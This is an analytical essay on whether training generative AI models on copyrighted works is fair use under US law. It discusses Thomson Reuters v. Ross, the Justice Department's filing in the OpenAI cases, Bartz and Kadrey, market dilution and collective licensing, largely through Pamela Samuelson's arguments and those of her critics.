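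The ruling's implications for generative AI are much less clear. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative because it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Generative models differ from Ross's tool in ways that could help either side. People use chatbots to translate, edit emails and write code, and few of these purposes match those of a newspaper or a novel. But while Ross's tool could not write headnotes, a generative model can write articles and stories that compete with the works it was trained on.

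The necessity argument is also stronger for developers of large language models than it was for Ross. Ross had a free substitute in ten million judicial opinions, but a developer that wants a model to learn from the full range of modern writing has nothing comparable. A developer that trained on one publisher's material to compete with that publisher would be in nearly the same position as Ross. This fits Samuelson's view that courts should not treat all training alike.

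Others expect the reasoning to apply more broadly. Madigan (2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. Ross indicated in October that it would seek a new appellate hearing, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

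### The Justice Department and the OpenAI cases

Four weeks before the *Ross* ruling, the US government took the opposite approach to training in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, the Department of Justice urged the New York court to treat training as a separate use from anything a user later does with the model. The Department called training "extraordinarily transformative" and said that potential outputs are irrelevant to whether training is fair. It said outputs that reconstruct a work might infringe, but a court should judge those individually.

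The Department relies mainly on *Warhol* to separate training from outputs. It quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. Samuelson accused an earlier Solicitor General of bringing this use-by-use approach into the case, but it now supports the separation on which her own argument depends. The Department also cites *Google Books*, where the Second Circuit assessed the search function, the snippets and the libraries' downloads separately.

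The Department uses the novelist Joan Didion to show what would happen if courts treated training and outputs as a single use. As a teenager, Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If that typing and her later writing were a single use, the Department argues, she would have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. The example is a good reason not to treat a new work as infringing merely because its author learned by copying. It does not show that the typing itself was fair use, which is the question that training copies raise.

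The Department goes further than Samuelson, who thinks infringing outputs could count against the training itself. Sag agrees with most of the filing but finds it too categorical on this point. He imagines a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a system that reliably produces stories close to J. K. Rowling's protected characters, plots and expression. He writes that it would be artificial to ignore those stories when judging the training. He would analyse training and outputs separately but let how a developer handles outputs influence the decision on training.

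This middle position seems better than the Department's, because a court that refused to look at what a product ordinarily does would ignore useful evidence of why the developer copied millions of works. The middle position also matches how the Third Circuit reasoned about Ross's product, though that court was concerned with competition, not infringing outputs.

The filing may carry less weight than its source suggests. The government told the court that it has a strong interest in American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral adviser, and the judge does not have to adopt its position. Samuelson and Gergen noted that the Supreme Court had rejected the government's position on fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), where the government supported the copyright owner. Ross tried to use the new statement in its appeal. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence,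 according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters later that month.

Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use in the OpenAI cases as of November 2026. The cases include claims about outputs as well as training, because the court refused in 2025 to dismiss allegations that some of the models' outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. He must follow *Warhol* but need not follow *Ross*, so he could adopt the Department's strict separation, Sag's looser one, or the critics' view that training and the finished product serve a single purpose.

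## Market harm and licensing: her critics' case and her replies

Even a court that treats training as a separate use with its own purpose must consider how that use affects the market for the works. Samuelson's critics make their strongest case on this issue.

### What authors say they lose

Developers copied millions of works to build commercial products and paid most of the authors nothing. Samuelson set out the authors' side in a November 2025 talk, published in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (2026). The authors say that models produce good material only because they learned from good material, and that the models' output now competes with the works they were trained on. They claim to lose both the licence fees that developers did not pay and the readers and customers that AI output takes away.

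Real examples support the first claim. Getty Images licenses its photographs for training. The New York Times had a business licensing its archive for text and data mining, and was negotiating such a licence with OpenAI before it sued. The critics can also cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit held that an oil company's scientists could not photocopy journal articles without paying. As Samuelson explains it, the Copyright Clearance Center had "cured" the market failure by offering licences. Judge Stein has to follow that decision in the OpenAI cases.

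The second claim is market dilution, the theory that large amounts of non-infringing AI output harm authors by crowding their market. The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, endorsed the theory in a May 2025 report on AI training. It concluded that some training is fair, but that developers go beyond fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to produce material that competes with them, especially if they obtained the works illegally. Musicologize's *Record Business Dilution Theory* notes that the Office itself called dilution "uncharted territory". The report does not bind courts. President Trump fired the head of the Office the day after she released it, and she has said he did so because of its conclusions.

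The plaintiffs suing OpenAI have taken up the theory. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, they submitted an expert report based on a paper about dilution that Tuhin Chakrabarty co-wrote, and OpenAI asked the judge to strike both the report and the paper.

### Her replies

Samuelson first replies that courts want evidence of harm. "Just making copies is not enough", she told a RightsTech audience in 2024. A copyright owner has to show actual or likely damage to a market that exists or is likely to develop.

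She supports this with history. In 1982 David Ladd, then head of the Copyright Office, warned that photocopiers and home taping would devastate the copyright industries, and he objected to making copyright owners prove harm at all. Two years later the Supreme Court allowed home taping of television by five votes to four. Samuelson finds today's warnings similar. The history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the warnings are wrong this time, because generative AI can produce new works, such as screenplays, and video recorders could not.

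Her second reply is that counting lost licence fees as market harm is circular. Suppose a photographer sues a developer and lists the unpaid training fee as the harm. The developer owed that fee only if it needed a licence, which is the question the court has to decide. Samuelson says courts have generally recognised this problem. The journal publisher that sued over photocopying at the National Institutes of Health lost even though it was willing to sell licences. Other companies paid Sega for the right to make games for its console, but Accolade did not have to.

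Judge Eumi Lee made a similar point when she refused to restrain Anthropic before trial. She objected that the music publishers wanted her to define a licensing market for AI training while fair use "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025).

Under *Texaco*, courts can avoid circularity by counting lost licence fees only where a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. Samuelson accepts that test, which limits her reply. She therefore concedes that Getty, the Times and Universal Music, which all have active licensing programmes, have a better chance than most other plaintiffs. Her circularity argument is strongest against authors whom nobody has offered to pay for training, and it should weaken as developers sign more licences.

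Her third reply, about public benefit, draws on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, was fair use. Google copied the code so that programmers who knew Java could easily write apps for Android phones. The Court told courts to weigh the copyright owner's likely losses against the public benefits of the copying, and to consider whether those benefits include new creative work. Samuelson quotes the decision's description of fair use as a "context-based check" on the copyright monopoly. She also notes that nearly 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI by late 2024, and that development could move abroad if US courts reject the fair use defence.

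*Google v. Oracle* helps AI developers, but the code in that case was largely functional, and the Court said it was further from the core of copyright than most programs. The public benefit test can also favour authors. If AI output discouraged people from writing, the public would lose the books they would have written.

### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in California applied these arguments to generative AI within two days of each other in June 2025. Three authors had sued over the training of Claude in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and another group of authors had sued over the training of Llama in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both judges held that the training was fair use on the evidence before them.

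Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's use "quintessentially transformative", and Judge Vince Chhabria thought Meta's was highly transformative. Both cautioned that a transformative purpose did not settle whether the use was fair.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup divided Anthropic's conduct into three uses. He approved the training and the company's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the paper. But Anthropic had also downloaded seven million pirated books and kept them in a library. Alsup found against the company on all four fair use factors for that use, because it should have bought the books. Chhabria thought that Meta's use of pirated books did not "move the needle", because fair use depends on whether the use is objectively fair, not on whether the user acted in good faith.

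The *Bartz* plaintiffs conceded that the copies made for training had not displaced demand for their books. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria called the lost-sales argument a "clear loser" because Meta's filters stopped Llama from reproducing more than small pieces of a book.

The claim for licence fees also failed in both cases. The authors' economists pointed to an emerging market for training licences, and the companies' economists answered that millions of separate deals would be unworkable. Neither judge relied on the economists. As Samuelson explains in *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*, both judges held that training was not a market that authors were entitled to control. This rule goes further than the circularity problem because it applies whether or not anyone is buying licences. If appeals courts adopt it, Getty's existing sales may help the company less than Samuelson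 expects. She says she does not know whether the rule would survive an appeal.

Facing a December 2025 trial over the pirated library, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers roughly half a million registered books, or about $3,000 each. At the statutory rates, a jury could have awarded between $375 million and $75 billion for that many works. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

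Samuelson considers it an exaggeration to say that authors will receive $3,000 per book, because publishers own many of the copyrights and will take a share. Anthropic's settlement is also a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because the company had already won on the training claim and was paying to settle claims of piracy.

### Whether dilution counts as harm

Meta won in *Kadrey* only because the authors had argued the wrong kind of harm. Chhabria thought dilution was their best theory, but they had offered no meaningful evidence of it. In a passage that Barry Sookman (2025) quotes, Chhabria wrote that the question of market harm would have gone to trial if they had offered any evidence a jury could use. He expected that plaintiffs who produced such evidence in other cases would often win on the fourth factor.

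Chhabria accepted that no precedent supported the theory, but he said courts had never faced a technology that could produce competing works so quickly. He thought romance novels, gardening books and news articles might suffer badly, while memoirs might not. He also thought new writers might struggle to find readers, but famous novelists could rely on their reputations.

Alsup had called dilution "science fiction" at a hearing, and he rejected it in his ruling. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an "explosion of competing works". Chhabria thought the comparison was bad because a class of children cannot generate countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He is right that the scale is very different, but that alone does not explain why competition from non-infringing works becomes a copyright harm once there is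 enough of it.

Samuelson sides with Alsup. She writes that Chhabria built his analysis on "one speculation after another", and that copyright law generally encourages people to create new works that do not infringe. At Colorado she asked how a court could tell which romance novelists an AI-written romance had harmed, and whether it had harmed all of them. She also pointed out that users produce the output, so the theory might make them infringers too. She says "copyright is not a jobs program" in reply to those who fear for writers' livelihoods.

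One of her objections here is that nobody has proved that AI output is crowding out authors. A good market study could answer that objection. Chhabria would largely agree with her about the need for proof, since the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost because they did not provide it. The other objection is that copyright does not protect authors from competition by non-infringing works, however well they document their losses. If that is correct, the study that OpenAI wants struck would be irrelevant even if its findings were sound.

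Samuelson's allies focus on the second objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in its brief in the music publishers' case that copyright does not recognise dilution as a harm (EFF, 2026). Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, describes a similar brief in which Authors Alliance warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". A publisher might, for example, use a dilution rule against a writing school whose graduates copied passages for practice and then filled a genre with cheap novels. Neither group is independent of Samuelson, who co-founded Authors Alliance and in 2024 chaired it and sat on the Foundation's board.

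Rozenshtein and Samuelson also discussed whether Chhabria contradicted himself by holding that authors have no right to control the market for training licences while being willing to protect them from dilution. The two harms differ, although neither Rozenshtein nor Samuelson could see how. A lost training fee counts as a loss only if the developer needed a licence, whereas a novelist who sells fewer novels has lost money whatever the court decides about licences. Dilution therefore avoids the circularity problem, but it still has to overcome the rule that copyright protects only expression.

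Some evidence suggests that AI-generated music has not yet done much damage to the music market. Complete Music Update (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had quoted Universal's statement to investors that it saw no sign of AI royalty dilution being a material issue for its revenue. The statement is awkward for Universal as a plaintiff, but companies like to reassure their investors, and a large label's revenue may be a poor measure of what happens to new songwriters.

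Samuelson acknowledges that generative AI hurts some creators, particularly visual artists. Programmers' jobs may be in danger too, but she doubts that the use of their open-source code is the reason. Her research centre at Berkeley used to commission conference logos from an art firm, and she says generative AI now does a pretty good job of them. She asked whether the firm should have a claim against the centre, and for how much, and said she did not know. It would be hard to trace the firm's loss to the copying of any particular picture.

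Between January and early December 2026, no court ruled on dilution in a generative AI case. Judge Lee heard the fair use arguments in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over song lyrics, on 21 October but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the company's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. In November, a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic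 And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

The next ruling may come in *In re Mosaic LLM*, in which authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML over Books3, a collection of pirated books that MosaicML admits downloading. The authors' lawyers have also pointed the judge to the disputed dilution paper. The court moved its hearing on both sides' requests for summary judgment from 30 October to 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

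### Collective licensing

Many people would rather see developers pay authors than have either side win outright. One way to do this is collective licensing, in which one body would license many owners' works and divide the fees among them. Samuelson finds the idea attractive, but in the keynote that Silicon Flatirons transcribed, she said, "I just don't know how we get there." She described four possible routes.

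The first is voluntary licensing, which the Copyright Office and most copyright industry groups prefer. The Copyright Clearance Center already offers training licences, but Samuelson says it does not hold the necessary rights in most authors' works. Europe has many collecting societies, which license works on behalf of large groups of authors, but the United States has few outside music.

Congress could instead create a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works without permission if they paid a set fee. US law already does this for some uses of music and for cable and satellite retransmission of broadcasts. Samuelson thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass such a law for AI. She also thinks training differs in kind from the uses covered by earlier schemes, because those uses exploited a work's expression and training does not.

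The third route is a class action settlement, which the parties in the Google Books litigation tried. The Authors Guild sued Google in 2005, and three years later the two sides and a group of publishers proposed a settlement that would have worked much like a collective licence. Google would have paid $60 for each book it had scanned, and could have sold access to books through subscriptions unless the copyright owners opted out. A new registry would have collected 63 percent of the revenue for copyright owners, and Google would have kept 37 percent.

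Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011. He objected that it would give Google rights to sell whole books, when the lawsuit was about scanning them and showing snippets. He also thought Congress should decide what to do about books whose owners never came forward. Samuelson had opposed the settlement on behalf of academic authors. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for digitised books, but dropped the plan after mostly negative responses. An AI settlement that licensed future training for every author who did not opt out would probably meet Chin's objections again. The Bartz settlement was easier to approve partly because it paid for past piracy.

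Finally, as Chhabria suggested, a court that found infringement might order the developer to pay for continued use instead of forbidding it. But such an order would cover only the parties before the court, leaving out anyone who had neither sued nor belonged to a class.

Every route requires working out whom to pay. Copyright covers holiday photographs and forum posts as well as novels, and much online material has no reliable ownership information. Even for published books, someone might have to read each contract to find out whether the author or the publisher holds the training rights, since older contracts did not mention them. Publishers usually have the digital files that developers want, but authors may own the rights.

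The Authors Guild and the publishers think they would need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together. A licence requirement could also protect the largest AI companies from competition, because they trained their early models without paying for licences and newcomers would have to pay.

The cost of making payments is another obstacle. Samuelson said that with billions of works, it would be very expensive to get even 50 cents or $50 to everyone. To illustrate with a calculation that is not hers, suppose a developer paid for each of the 5.85 billion image links in LAION's largest dataset. The total would be about $2.9 billion at $0.50 a link, roughly twice the Bartz settlement, and about $293 billion at $50 a link. These totals leave out the cost of finding the owners, which could easily exceed 50 cents per owner. Payments might be simpler in practice, since one photographer or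 agency can own thousands of the pictures.

Some of Samuelson's European colleagues would avoid this problem with a levy on commercial AI services. Under one colleague's proposal, developers could train freely, and the levy's proceeds would support authors in general. Nobody would then have to work out what each picture contributed to a model. The levy would still need legislation, which technology can outgrow. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio tape recorders to compensate the music industry but exempted computer hard drives, and people soon copied music onto those.

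Samuelson also worries that a broad ruling against OpenAI could make it unlawful for university researchers and students to train their own models. She thinks their noncommercial work is less likely to harm the market, but that the companies being sued have no reason to stress that difference. She has encouraged some of the researchers and students to consider filing a brief.

In February 2024 she predicted that the cases would tip towards fair use if licensing proved impossible, but she has since become more guarded. By November 2025 she acknowledged that this argument sounds as if a company that copied a few works would have to pay for them, while one that copied billions would get them for free. She called that "not very, shall I say, persuasive". Developers do better to argue that training is fair because of its purpose and its limited effect on sales, since that argument would apply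 equally to a company that copied a thousand books.
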